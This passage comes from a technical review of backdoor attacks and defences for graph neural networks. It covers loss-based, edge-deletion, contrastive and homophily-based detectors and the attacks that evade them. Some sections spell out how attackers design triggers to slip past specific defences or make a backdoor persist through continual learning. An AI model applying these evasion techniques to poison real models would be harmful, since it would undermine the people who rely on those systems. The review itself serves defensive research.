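LoSplit tries to use training losses to separate poisoned nodes from clean ones. The defender trains the model for a limited number of early epochs and records the loss of every labelled node. The losses form a compact group in most classes but split into smaller groups in the target class, which helps the defender identify it. One of these smaller groups contains mainly poisoned nodes. The defender then rescales the losses in each epoch, looks for a point that splits them in two, and chooses the epoch in which the two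 groups are furthest apart.

The defender measures loss with reverse cross-entropy (RCE). If p is the probability of the node's given label, the two losses are

ordinary cross-entropy = −log p

reverse cross-entropy = A(1 − p)

where A is a positive constant that replaces an infinite term. The next table uses illustrative probabilities and sets A to 4.

| Node | p | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy |
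|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Typical clean | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| Hard clean | 0.01 | 4.61 | 3.96 |

If the defender rescales each column to run from 0 to 1, the typical clean node is at 0.13 with cross-entropy but at 0.45 with RCE. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few hard nodes can widen the range and leave the others close together after rescaling.

Training on RCE should also widen the lead of nodes that the model fits early. With cross-entropy, the push on a node is 1 − p, which shrinks as p rises. With RCE, the push is proportional to p(1 − p), which grows until p reaches 0.5. On a seven-class graph, p(1 − p) is 0.12 for a node that starts at p = 1/7 and 0.25 for one that has reached 0.5.

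*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) provides separate evidence, using images. In an older defence called DBD, ordinary cross-entropy left a large overlap between clean and poisoned images, and RCE separated them better. But a few poisoned images whose true class was the target class still looked clean, and the model relearned the backdoor from them.

LoSplit makes the final split by fitting a Gaussian mixture, a combination of bell-shaped curves, to the losses and assigning each node to the most likely curve. It then relabels the suspected nodes at random, which breaks the link between trigger and target class without restoring the true labels, since most of the random ones are wrong. It also uses gradient ascent to raise the suspected nodes' loss on their original labels, as in ABL. The model trains on the remaining nodes as usual.

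Jin and colleagues tested the method against GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and SPEAR, an attack that changes only node features. They report a large reduction in ASR, high clean accuracy and better results than RIGBD. Removing RCE, the choice of epoch or the unlearning step significantly weakened the defence. A moderate number of early epochs worked best. This is consistent with drift, since the groups have not yet separated at the very start and overlap again later.

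Jin and colleagues report almost no false alarms on a clean graph, where accuracy was nearly the same as without the defence. False alarms were a risk because a mixture model can split almost any set of losses in two, even when no samples are poisoned.

### How far this answers the objection

LoSplit supports part of Yu and colleagues' argument, because drift does make low loss an unreliable sign of poisoning after the first epochs. It also shows that the sign can be useful for a short time, and that a defender can choose when to use it without knowing which nodes are poisoned.

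The answer is strongest for dirty-label attacks with enough poisoned nodes to form a group. On Cora, a mixture model would have to separate UGBA's 10 poisoned nodes from roughly 40 genuine ones. If there were only two or three poisoned nodes, it might be impossible to distinguish them from a few easy clean nodes.

Clean-label attacks should also be harder to catch. CGBA and BA-Logic choose nodes whose class the model is unsure about, so the loss on those nodes starts higher and may take longer to fall. The poisoned images that escaped the older defence were also correctly labelled. If LoSplit found clean-label poisoned nodes, random relabelling would replace their correct labels with mostly wrong ones.

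An adaptive attacker could try to make the model learn the trigger more slowly. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested this on images. The defence adds a branch meant to absorb poisoned samples early in training, and the attacker designs triggers that this branch learns poorly. This worked in the attacker's own model, where the ASR was 99.84% in the main branch and 55.59% in the extra one. But when the defender trained a new model, the extra branch absorbed the poisoned samples, and the final ASR was 0.01%. The triggers apparently transferred poorly between training runs. A graph attacker who relies on a surrogate model could have the same difficulty, though drift might help by hiding the poisoned nodes sooner.

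### Memorisation and low homophily

NCMemo, a framework presented at NeurIPS 2025, measures how much GNNs memorise node labels and links more memorisation to lower homophily. When a node's neighbours provide little information about its label, the model has to rely more on the individual node.

Poisoned nodes also tend to have low homophily. The table shows more measurements from *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* of the average similarity between a node's features and those of its neighbours.

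| Graph | Clean nodes | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Pubmed | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Flickr | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Poisoned nodes scored lower than clean nodes in every case, although the difference was very small for SPEAR on Flickr. In the SPEAR runs on OGB-arxiv, clean nodes averaged 0.81. In a dirty-label attack, the false label probably also disagrees with the labels of most neighbours.

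The claim that GNNs memorise poisoned nodes is only an inference, because NCMemo studies label memorisation in ordinary training and the table measures feature similarity. If the backdoor works, the model can learn the trigger from the other poisoned nodes, so leaving one out should change little and its memorisation score should be low. NCMemo's finding may apply better to failed attacks. When an attacker poisons too few nodes for the model to learn the trigger, the model can still lower its loss by memorising them, and low homophily would make this more likely. A defender might then find suspicious nodes in a model that has no working backdoor.

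### Attackers who use training dynamics

Attackers can monitor training too. *Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification via Data Augmentation and Dynamic Poisoning* (ECML PKDD 2025) criticises earlier attacks for choosing poisoned graphs at random. Its attack chooses them dynamically by counting forgetting events, in which the model misclassifies a sample it had previously classified correctly. The triggers are changes that resemble ordinary data augmentation, such as removing edges based on how many connections their nodes have.

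Samples that the model repeatedly forgets during training keep influencing it, because the cross-entropy gradient grows whenever the predicted probability of the label drops. Each poisoned graph of this kind therefore contributes more to the model learning the trigger, so the attacker may need fewer of them.

This choice might also help against loss-based defences, because a sample whose loss repeatedly rises again is less likely to stay among those with the lowest loss. However, ABL and LoSplit select samples in the first epochs, before many forgetting events can occur, so the advantage against them is uncertain. Few-shot tuning limits the method in a similar way, since its few rounds leave little time for a model to forget anything.

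### Whether a backdoor survives later training

A deployed model may train on new data for much longer than a brief fine-tuning. *BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied graph continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks and is meant to retain the earlier ones. It divided CoraFull, a citation network with 70 classes, into 35 tasks of two classes each, and the attacker could intervene only during the first task.

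The table shows results after the last task for PDGNNs, a system that replays stored information from earlier tasks. In the easier test, the model is given the task a node belongs to and classifies the node into one of two classes. In the harder test, there are 70 possible classes. P-Trojan is an attack on language models, adapted here to graphs.

| Attack | Two classes: ASR, clean accuracy | All classes: ASR, clean accuracy |
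|---|---|---|
| None | –, 92.8% | –, 78.1% |
| GTA | 49.8%, 72.6% | 3.1%, 16.4% |
| UGBA | 54.5%, 84.8% | 3.1%, 15.9% |
| SPEAR | 52.3%, 84.8% | 3.1%, 17.2% |
| P-Trojan | 89.4%, 85.3% | 67.9%, 58.7% |
| BadGCL | 99.5%, 92.5% | 98.7%, 77.9% |

Guessing between two classes would give an ASR of about 50%, so little of the ordinary backdoors seems to remain in either test. But clean accuracy also collapsed, from 78% to about 16% in the harder test. Poisoning part of one task seems unlikely to have caused this collapse across 34 later tasks with clean data. These models forgot nearly everything, so their results don't show that clean training removes a backdoor from a model that retains its other knowledge.

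BadGCL links the backdoor to knowledge that the system tries to keep. The attacker first trains a clean model on the first task and then freezes it while designing the trigger. Let g_c and g_b be the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss, meaning the directions in which each loss rises fastest. A small training step of size η that lowers the clean loss changes the backdoor loss by about

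−η(g_b · g_c)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, this change is negative, and a step that preserves the first task also strengthens the backdoor. The attacker therefore trains the trigger to align the gradients. Another term makes the trigger shift a node's representation by a similar amount and in a similar direction after every layer of message passing. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the model on the poisoned data, stopping early so that the model doesn't overfit to individual poisoned nodes.

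A weakness of the explanation is that the attacker measures g_c after training on the clean task, when the clean loss is near its minimum and its gradient is close to zero. The direction of such a small gradient may be largely noise from the sample of data used to calculate it. The accompanying theorem assumes only that the gradient is not exactly zero.

The experiments support the method better. Without the term for message passing, ASR in the harder test fell from 98.7% to 92.5%. Without gradient alignment, the backdoor persisted poorly, but emphasizing alignment too much made it harder to implant. Shuffling the tasks made little difference. On Reddit, average ASR in the harder test was still 93.0% when both the task order and the poisoned task were random.

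Replay could explain some of this persistence, because the stored information comes from a task that contained poisoned nodes. But it can't fully explain persistence in a system that stores no examples. BadGCL also reached an ASR of 97.9% on CoraFull in the easier test against SSRM, which Li and colleagues classify as limiting changes to the model instead of replaying data. In another test, they replaced a later task with the poisoned first task, and ASR rose. They attribute the rise to harmless revision reinforcing the backdoor, but if the repeated data still contained poisoned nodes, the model was poisoned again.

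BadGCL's ASR stayed above 89% under all five defences that Li and colleagues tried, including outlier detection and RIGBD. None of the five selects nodes by early training loss. A defence that did would have to run during the first task, when the attacker in this study controls the loss function, the optimisation and the model's parameters as well as part of the data. An attacker who can only poison the data lacks that control over training, so the BadGCL results don't show that a backdoor from data poisoning alone would last as long.

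## 2024 to 2026: finding poisoned nodes by disturbing the graph and comparing models

Loss-based defences have to catch poisoned nodes in the first epochs. A defender can instead train a model fully on the poisoned graph and then study what its predictions depend on. RIGBD (ICLR 2025) does this by deleting edges. DShield, also from 2025, compares the trained model with one trained without labels. CoGBD, from May 2026, checks how well each node's features fit its neighbourhood.

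### RIGBD: deleting edges at random

A backdoored model has to classify nodes normally when they carry no trigger, so cutting the edge between a poisoned node and its trigger should change the prediction sharply. Zhang and colleagues tested this on OGB-arxiv with 565 DPGBA triggers, deleting one edge at a time. Deleting trigger edges changed predictions far more than deleting other edges, although DPGBA generates triggers that resemble ordinary nodes.

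Checking every edge separately is slow, and it fails when two edges attach the trigger. RIGBD therefore deletes many edges at once. The defender trains a model on the poisoned graph and records p(v), its predicted probabilities for each labelled node v. The defender then deletes every edge with probability β, records the new prediction, restores the graph and repeats this K times. The node's score is

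s(v) = Σ KL( p(v), p_k(v) ), summed over the K rounds

where p_k(v) is the prediction in round k. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. On OGB-arxiv, ten such rounds took 0.09 seconds, compared with 42.56 seconds for checking edges one by one.

The model in this test combines only the features of a node's neighbours, excluding the node's own. Otherwise, deleting neighbours would give the node's own features more weight and could change the predictions for clean nodes too. If a node loses all its neighbours in a round, the defender restores them for that round.

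### A worked example with 20 rounds

Suppose there are two classes, the drop rate is 0.5, and the model uses only immediate neighbours. A poisoned node has one trigger edge and four ordinary neighbours. The model gives the target class a probability of 98% with the trigger and 5% without it.

The trigger edge disappears in half of the rounds. In one round out of 32, however, all five edges disappear and the defender restores them. The trigger is therefore missing in 15/32 of the rounds, or about 9.4 out of 20. Each of those rounds adds

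0.98 × ln(0.98/0.05) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.95) = 2.84

to the score, for a total of about 26.6.

A clean node has ten neighbours that all support its label. About five remain in a typical round, and they still support it. Even if the probability of its label fell from 95% to 92% in every round, each round would add only 0.007 to its score, for a total of 0.14. The poisoned node's score is about 190 times as high.

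Restoring lost neighbours makes the test weaker for nodes with few neighbours. If the poisoned node had only one ordinary neighbour, it would be without its trigger in just 5 of the 20 rounds. If the trigger were its only neighbour, the node would never lose it, and in this simple model the score would stay at zero. Clean nodes show the same effect. In all nine graphs that Zhang and colleagues examined, nodes with one neighbour had lower average scores than nodes with two.

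### When several edges attach the trigger

If two edges connect the trigger to the node, deleting only one barely changes the prediction because the other remains. Random deletion removes both in a quarter of the rounds. The table extends this calculation to more edges, again with 20 rounds and a drop rate of 0.5. It assumes that one remaining trigger edge is enough to keep the node in the target class, and that the node has so many ordinary neighbours that it almost never loses them all.

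| Trigger edges | Expected rounds with all of them missing | Chance that this never happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 5 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 28% |

Zhang and colleagues tested two edges on OGB-arxiv. Checking edges one at a time failed to stop the attack, while the full method brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero. They did not test three or four edges, but a defender could respond to these with more rounds or a higher drop rate. Each added edge also makes the trigger a larger and more visible part of the node's neighbourhood.

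### What the theory covers

The theory mainly concerns clean nodes. It assumes that a node's class determines the distribution of its features, and that these features are independent of one another and no larger than B. By one theorem, random deletion leaves a clean node's expected representation unchanged after one layer. The proof replaces the random number of remaining neighbours with its average, which isn't exact for a GCN's weights. The result does hold for a plain average, because every neighbour is equally likely to remain.

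A second theorem limits how far the representation is likely to stray from its expected value in one round:

P( distance ≥ t ) ≤ 2M · exp( −k t² / (2ρ²B²M) )

Here k is the number of remaining neighbours, M is the number of features, and ρ is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector. The bound falls as k rises, so clean nodes with many neighbours should be the most stable.

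For most nodes, though, the bound is too loose to be useful. If features are never negative, the distance can't exceed ρB√M anyway, and the bound is tighter than that only when k is greater than 2 ln(2M). On Pubmed, which has 500 features, at least 14 neighbours would have to remain, so the node would need to start with about 28. The average Pubmed node has between four and five. Neither theorem shows that a poisoned node's prediction will change, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

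The formula also leaves unclear how RIGBD detects one-node triggers. If a two-layer model leaves out a node's own features in both layers, the node receives features only from nodes exactly two steps away. A trigger node attached by a single edge is one step away, so its features would never reach the poisoned node. Yet RIGBD found between 84% and 99% of the nodes poisoned with one-node UGBA triggers. Either the implementation differs from the formula, or the test responds to something other than the trigger's features.

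### From scores to a trained model

The defender ranks the labelled nodes by score and takes the label of the top node as the target class. They then go down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and treat every node above that pair as a suspect. If T is the target class and the list begins T, T, T, A, T, T, B, A, the first six nodes are suspects, and the one labelled A is probably a false alarm. On a clean graph the labels at the top are usually mixed, so the search soon stops. Clean accuracy on such graphs fell by at most 0.6 points.

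This rule assumes a single target class. If an attacker split the poisoned nodes equally between two target classes and the two groups were randomly mixed at the top of the list, the search would stop after about five suspects on average, no matter how many poisoned nodes there were.

Removing the suspects and retraining is not enough, because some triggers can sway even a clean model. The defender therefore keeps the suspects, with their triggers attached, and trains a new model to minimise

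Σ log f(v)_t over the suspects + Σ ordinary loss over the other labelled nodes

where f(v)_t is the probability that the model gives the target class. The first sum teaches the model to avoid the target class when it sees a trigger, and this can also protect it from similar triggers that the defender missed. With only two rounds and a drop rate of 0.1, RIGBD found 17.4% of the poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, close to the 19% chance that a single edge disappears at least once. ASR still fell to 1.86%. When the researchers simply removed the same nodes and trained as usual, it was about 80%.

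The first sum has the same weakness as the unlearning loss that MADE replaced, since its downward push on the probability does not weaken as the probability approaches zero. RIGBD probably avoids serious damage because so few of the nodes it suspects are clean.

### RIGBD's results and limits

The table shows results against DPGBA with 20 rounds and a drop rate of 0.5. Recall is the share of poisoned nodes that the defender found, and precision is the share of suspected nodes that were poisoned.

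| Graph | Poisoned nodes | ASR, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after | Recall, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 40 | 97.7%, 0.01% | 83.3%, 85.2% | 100%, 100% |
| Pubmed | 160 | 98.6%, 0.03% | 85.2%, 84.6% | 85%, 91% |
| Flickr | 160 | 90.8%, 0% | 44.9%, 43.8% | 98%, 100% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 95.6%, 0% | 65.7%, 65.2% | 91%, 94% |

Across six graphs and three attacks (GTA, UGBA and DPGBA), RIGBD kept ASR at or below 0.34% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.1 points. This ASR is lower than ordinary errors would produce because the training step specifically discourages the target class. Poisoning fewer nodes did not help the attacker. With 10 poisoned nodes on Cora, RIGBD found nine and reduced ASR from 87.8% to 0.05%.

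Zhang and colleagues also tested RIGBD on three small networks, Wisconsin, Cornell and Texas, in which connected nodes usually have different labels. Clean nodes with few neighbours were less stable there. In Wisconsin, clean nodes with two neighbours had an average score of 1.94, compared with 6.08 for poisoned nodes; in Cora the figures were 0.66 and 12.70. RIGBD still reduced ASR from above 92% to below 4%, although on Texas only 70% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned.

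RIGBD is most useful against triggers that look ordinary, because its score depends on a trigger's influence rather than its appearance. But the clean-label attack BA-Logic still largely succeeded against it. The hardest attack for RIGBD to detect should be one that adds no trigger edge, such as SPEAR, which writes the trigger into the node's own features. Zhang and colleagues left such attacks out of scope, arguing that creating fake accounts is more practical than altering a target's attributes. That is reasonable when the target belongs to somebody else, but fraudsters can edit their own profiles.

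*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, says that existing graph defences often remove many clean nodes or leave part of the trigger's effect. Other researchers who reran RIGBD have measured higher attack success rates than the RIGBD paper reported.

### DShield: a second model that never sees the labels

DShield looks for two signs of poisoning. The first, semantic drift, comes from false labels. A model trained on the poisoned graph with its labels places falsely labeled nodes close to genuine nodes of the target class, while a model trained without labels keeps them far apart. The second, attribute over-emphasis, comes from clean-label attacks, which alter nodes' features but leave their true labels in place. The model then relies too heavily on the altered features.

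Yu and colleagues train the label-free model by contrastive learning, comparing two altered copies of the graph, as in the pre-training for graph prompt learning. Each copy lacks some edges and features, and the model is also trained to reconstruct the original features. The labels still influence the label-free model indirectly, because the ordinary model helps decide which edges and features to remove.

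The defender then examines each class separately. For every pair of nodes with the same label, the semantic difference is

D_s = max( 0, distance in the label-free model − distance in the ordinary model )

Two genuine nodes might be 3 apart without labels and 2 apart with them, a difference of 1. A genuine node and a falsely labelled one might be 9 apart without labels and 2 apart with them, a difference of 7.

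For the second sign, the defender keeps the features that contributed to each node's prediction and compresses them into a shorter list with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. The distance between two compressed lists is D_a. The two measures are then combined as

D = [ std(D_s) · D_s + std(D_a) · D_a ] / [ std(D_s) + std(D_a) ]

where std is the standard deviation, so the measure that varies more counts for more.

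A clustering algorithm looks for one main group containing more than half of the class and treats the rest as possibly poisoned. This fails if the attacker poisoned more than half of the nodes with the target label. Yu and colleagues used 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, but the 565 used in the RIGBD tests would outnumber the roughly 420 genuinely labeled nodes in an average class.

Clean classes also contain unusual nodes, so the defender measures how far each class's candidates lie from the class's main group and acts only on classes where this distance is exceptionally large. The defender then trains a new model on the remaining nodes while raising its loss on the poisoned ones. As the loss on the poisoned nodes grows, a logarithm weakens the push to raise it further. RIGBD's training step does not do this.

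Anyone who reimplements DShield should check two of its printed formulas. One keeps features that raise the loss, which are evidence against the label, and the other selects the ordinary classes instead of the exceptional ones.

### DShield's results

The evaluation covers 21 attacks on seven datasets, with GCN and GAT as the victim models. Twelve are ordinary attacks on node classification, five are adaptive or combined, and four target whole graphs. The next table gives results for a GCN, with 10 poisoned nodes on Cora and 40 on Pubmed. GCBA is a clean-label attack that alters features to move a node's representation towards the target class.

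| Attack | Cora: ASR, before and after | Cora: clean accuracy, before and after | Pubmed: ASR, before and after | Pubmed: clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 96.2%, 0.7% | 82.7%, 81.9% | 96.5%, 0.7% | 85.1%, 85.3% |
| UGBA | 97.5%, 1.3% | 83.0%, 82.2% | 93.3%, 2.2% | 85.2%, 84.7% |
| DPGBA | 96.2%, 2.7% | 84.6%, 78.3% | 87.4%, 0% | 85.2%, 81.6% |
| GCBA | 81.7%, 1.1% | 84.7%, 81.2% | 78.9%, 1.9% | 85.3%, 84.2% |
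| PerCBA | 84.9%, 3.4% | 83.2%, 81.6% | 100%, 8.1% | 85.2%, 83.7% |

In the paper's headline comparison, against UGBA on Cora, DShield reduced ASR to 1.33%, while the next-best defence, pruning by similarity, left it at 54.47%. The gap is this large partly because the comparison left out RIGBD and outlier detection with DOMINANT, both of which had brought UGBA's ASR close to zero in their own authors' tests. DShield's results are more notable against the two clean-label attacks, for which pruning left ASR at 69% or more on Cora and above 95% on Pubmed.

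Each of the two signs catches an attack that the other mostly misses. On Cora, removing UMAP raised GCBA's ASR to 74.5%, while UGBA's stayed at 0.1%. Removing the reconstruction step raised UGBA's ASR to 63.8%, while GCBA's stayed at 0.3%.

Ordinary errors can explain some of the high ASRs that remained on Pubmed after DShield's defence, such as SBA's 35.9%. Pubmed has only three classes, and in the tests of combined and adaptive attacks, several kinds of trigger had an ASR of 38% to 40% on models trained without any poison. The results on OGB-arxiv are more worrying, because ordinary errors rarely fall in one particular class out of 40. GB-FGSM, an attack with a one-node trigger, still had an ASR of 35.7% against a GCN, and GTA had 31.9% against a GAT.

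DShield is also slow. It took about 64 seconds on Cora and 20 minutes on OGB-arxiv, where pruning took under four seconds. A faster software library reduced the OGB-arxiv time to three minutes.

### Attacks designed against DShield

Three of the tests combine two attacks, each with its own target class. The other two use adaptive attacks. AdaDA extends UGBA by training its own label-free model and designing triggers that keep poisoned nodes close to the target class in that model. AdaCA extends GCBA in a similar way to evade UMAP.

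| Attack | Cora: ASR, before and after | Pubmed: ASR, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| UGBA with LGCB, a one-node attack | 97.9%, 0.5% | 88.7%, 0.2% |
| UGBA with GCBA | 88.1%, 3.9% | 91.9%, 2.9% |
| GCBA with PerCBA | 74.8%, 8.5% | 89.0%, 13.4% |
| AdaDA | 84.5%, 4.4% | 88.7%, 32.6% |
| AdaCA | 89.9%, 0.7% | 87.9%, 5.7% |

AdaDA's 32.6% on Pubmed is lower than the 40.2% that its triggers achieved on a model trained without poison, so the defence removed any gain from the poisoning. But AdaDA did reduce clean accuracy, from 84.1% to 76.9% on Cora and from 85.2% to 79.2% on Pubmed.

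Yu and colleagues attribute the resistance to the attacker having no access to the models that DShield later trains on the finished graph. This explanation is incomplete, because attackers routinely design triggers on a surrogate model that then work on other models. Each adaptive attack also tries to hide only one of the two signs.

DShield detects poisoned nodes with correct labels when the attacker changes the nodes' own features, and it can also find ordinary-looking triggers with false labels. BA-Logic should be harder to detect than any of the attacks in these tests. Its labels are correct, so there should be little semantic drift, and its trigger is in attached nodes, while DShield examines how the model uses each node's own features.

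### CoGBD: does the node fit its neighbourhood?

*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* introduced CoGBD after finding that SPEAR defeats RIGBD. SPEAR alters about 2% of a node's features or five features, whichever is more, and does not change any edges. Deleting edges around its poisoned nodes changed predictions no more than deleting edges around clean nodes did.

Attached and written-in triggers may both involve a poor fit between a node and its surroundings. The paper calls this fit feature-based homophily and measures it by the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. In the previous section's measurements, poisoned nodes and trigger nodes both had lower averages than clean nodes, but the margin for trigger nodes varied widely. On OGB-arxiv, DPGBA's trigger nodes averaged 0.09, compared with about 0.8 for both UGBA's trigger nodes and clean nodes.

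According to one theorem, every effective backdoor lowers this measure on average, but the proof assumes most of its conclusion. Its first premise is that clean nodes score at least as high as the average for the whole graph. If every node is either clean or backdoored, then backdoored nodes can't average more than clean ones.

The argument about feature attacks has another gap. Suppose the attacker changes a node's features by λg + r, where g is the direction that favours the target class, λ is the strength of the change, and r is at right angles to g. If m is the average of the neighbours' features, and the inner product measures similarity, homophily changes by

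λ(g · m) + r · m

The proof assumes that g · m is negative on average and that the attacker has no reason to make r · m positive. An attacker who knows about CoGBD does have a reason to. If the g · m term is −0.14, choosing r so that the r · m term is +0.14 cancels it without reducing the push towards the target class.

### How CoGBD detects and retrains

CoGBD trains a network to reconstruct both a node's features and those of its neighbourhood. A node's error is

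e(v) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖m − m̂‖² + β‖x − m̂‖²

Here x and m are the features of the node and its neighbourhood, x̂ and m̂ are their reconstructions, and α and β are weights. The last term compares the node with its reconstructed neighbourhood. As with DOMINANT, unusual nodes should have larger errors.

The defender flags the 3% of nodes with the highest errors. It treats flagged nodes without labels as possible trigger nodes and removes their edges. It treats flagged nodes with labels as possible poisoned nodes, and training lowers the model's confidence in those labels.

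Many of the flagged nodes are clean. On OGB-arxiv, the flagged 3% of the training graph is about 4,100 nodes, but SPEAR poisoned only 565, so at least 86% of the flagged nodes were clean. CoGBD therefore weights each node in training by how suspicious it is. Without these weights, clean accuracy in the GTA test on OGB-arxiv fell from 65.1% to 60.5%. The printed formula for the weights has a minus sign that makes high-error nodes count as less suspicious, which contradicts the accompanying explanation.

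The next table shows the results for SPEAR.

| Graph | ASR, no defence | ASR, RIGBD | ASR, CoGBD | Clean accuracy, no defence and CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.3% | 62.3% | 0% | 84.1%, 83.4% |
| Pubmed | 92.8% | 90.0% | 7.3% | 84.9%, 84.8% |
| Flickr | 100% | 100% | 0% | 44.3%, 43.6% |
| OGB-arxiv | 96.6% | 96.6% | 0% | 66.9%, 67.2% |

CoGBD also kept the ASRs of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA below 3% on all four graphs. It did not need to find every poisoned node to do this. With one-node GTA triggers on OGB-arxiv, it found only 36% of the poisoned nodes but all of the trigger nodes, and the ASR was 0.1%.

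The 3% setting does not fit all the reported results. On Cora, the recall figures for UGBA imply that the defender caught 32 poisoned nodes and 85 trigger nodes. These 117 nodes are more than 4% of the whole graph, so the cut-off must have been above 3% in that test.

### Graphs with low homophily

CoGBD is likely to be less effective on graphs where ordinary nodes also differ from their neighbours. Because the cut-off is fixed, it wouldn't flag more nodes on such a graph, but it could flag unusual clean nodes in place of poisoned ones. Consistent differences might be manageable because the network could learn to predict them, but irregular ones would be harder, and the last term of the error penalises both kinds.

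Flickr is the only graph in the CoGBD tests that Zhang and colleagues class as having low homophily. CoGBD found all of SPEAR's poisoned nodes there, even though their average homophily was almost the same as clean nodes', so low homophily can't fully explain how CoGBD finds them. The reconstruction error also depends on the magnitude and combination of features, which cosine similarity can miss, so CoGBD may partly work as an ordinary outlier detector. Tests on Wisconsin, Cornell and Texas would show more clearly whether CoGBD depends on homophily.

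CoGBD defeats attacks that hide by leaving the graph's structure unchanged, and it can expose in-distribution triggers that don't suit the nodes they attach to. Of the attacks tested, only UGBA took all three error terms to stop. Removing any one term raised UGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv to between 43% and 56%, while SPEAR's stayed below 1%. DPGBA's ASR rose higher, to 78% without the neighbourhood term and 79% without the last, but stayed near zero without the first.

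CGBA, the clean-label attack by Xia and colleagues, should be harder to defend against than any of these. It trains its altered features to stay close to those of the node's neighbours. Its labels are also correct, so lowering the model's confidence in them would weaken what the model learns from genuine evidence. The CoGBD experiments don't include clean-label attacks or attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

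## 2026: can an attacker have both stealth and success?

SPEAR evades RIGBD, and CGBA may evade CoGBD, because each defence looks for a sign that some attack can avoid. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues argued that one sign is unavoidable, because a trigger must influence a prediction to change it. Their defence, PRAETORIAN, looks for triggers that get this influence from a few powerful nodes or from many nodes acting together. They expect each kind to leave a measurable trace.

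### What the theorem proves

The argument starts from a node's logits, the raw class scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let Δ(S) be the change in these scores when the attacker adds a part S of the trigger to the clean graph. The influence that belongs to S itself, beyond that of its smaller parts, is

Φ(S) = Δ(S) − Σ Φ(R), summed over every smaller part R of S

The external influence, EI, is the sum of Φ over single trigger nodes, and the internal correlation, IC, is the sum over all groups of two or more. The effect of the whole trigger T is Δ(T) = EI + IC.

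The theorem's main premise is that the effect of a successful trigger has at least some detectable size Θ. It then follows that

‖EI‖ ≥ Θ/2 or ‖IC‖ ≥ Θ/2

because two parts that are both smaller than Θ/2 can't add up to Θ. The reasoning is correct, but it holds for any quantity split in two and uses no property of GNNs.

It also does not guarantee that a defender can see the influence by examining one node at a time. In this invented example, each trigger raises the target-class score by 5.

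| Trigger | EI | IC | Effect of removing one node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nodes that add 1 each alone but 5 together | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Twenty independent nodes that add 0.25 each | 5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two nodes, either of which adds the full 5 alone | 10 | −5 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues state that spreading influence across many weak nodes necessarily strengthens the internal correlation. The second trigger is a counterexample, and it can occur in any model that simply adds up the messages from a node's neighbours. In the third case, either node is enough on its own, so removing one changes nothing.

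The premise is plausible at test time, when the trigger has to move most nodes into another class, but the necessary shift varies from node to node. If a node's own class leads the target class by m, the smallest change that closes the gap has length m/√2, which is almost zero for a node near the boundary. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) also finds that the minimum size of a successful trigger depends on the distribution of the clean data, so a single value of Θ is unlikely to suit every graph. The premise is even weaker for the training nodes that the defender examines, because a poisoned node with a correct label does not have to be moved into the target class.

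### Two scores that stand in for the theory

Calculating EI and IC exactly would require testing every possible subset of a trigger the defender hasn't yet found, so PRAETORIAN uses two simpler scores.

For the internal score, the defender trains a masked autoencoder, which hides the features of a random 10% of nodes and learns to reconstruct them from the surrounding graph. The defender then hides each node in turn and calculates

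internal score = 1 / (1 − c)³

where c is the cosine similarity between the real and reconstructed features. A similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 8, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 1,000. High scores are suspicious because a pattern that recurs in many triggers is easy to reconstruct. DOMINANT and CoGBD do the opposite and flag nodes with large reconstruction errors.

For the external score, the defender trains an ordinary classifier, hides one node's features and measures how far the predictions for its neighbours move:

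external score = average over the neighbours of KL(p, p′) + JS(p, p′)

Here p and p′ are a neighbour's predicted probabilities before and after. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence with an upper limit.

Yang and colleagues tested each score alone on OGB-arxiv. The table gives ASR after the defence.

| Attack | Internal score only | External score only | Both scores |
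|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 0.03% | 48.64% | 0.03% |
| GTA | 95.99% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| UGBA | 0.16% | 99.06% | 0.05% |
| DPGBA | 0.02% | 92.65% | 0.00% |

The two scores complement each other. The researchers explain that the internal score fails when a single trigger node acts on the poisoned node, as with GTA and UGBA, and that the external score fails on dense triggers, whose other nodes keep working when one disappears. UGBA doesn't fit this account on OGB-arxiv, where it was detected with the internal score but not with the external score. On Pubmed the pattern reversed, and UGBA's ASR was 54.40% with the internal score alone and 4.08% with the external score alone. The attacks learn how to attach their triggers, and the attachments can differ between graphs. DPGBA, for example, used one edge on Cora and three on OGB-arxiv.

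To combine the scores, the defender runs the detection once with each score and counts the suspected poisoned nodes and trigger nodes. Each score's weight is the product of its two counts, so a score that flags no nodes gets zero weight. On Pubmed, equal weights would have given SBA an ASR of 8.24% instead of 0.91%, and DPGBA 9.55% instead of 2.24%. A weakness of this rule is that it favours the score that flags more nodes, even if many of them are clean.

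### From scores to suspects

PRAETORIAN then turns the combined scores into a list of suspects:

1. The defender raises the scores to at least the third power and spreads them along the graph's edges, so that a trigger node's high score reaches the poisoned node. This step leaves out edges between labelled nodes.
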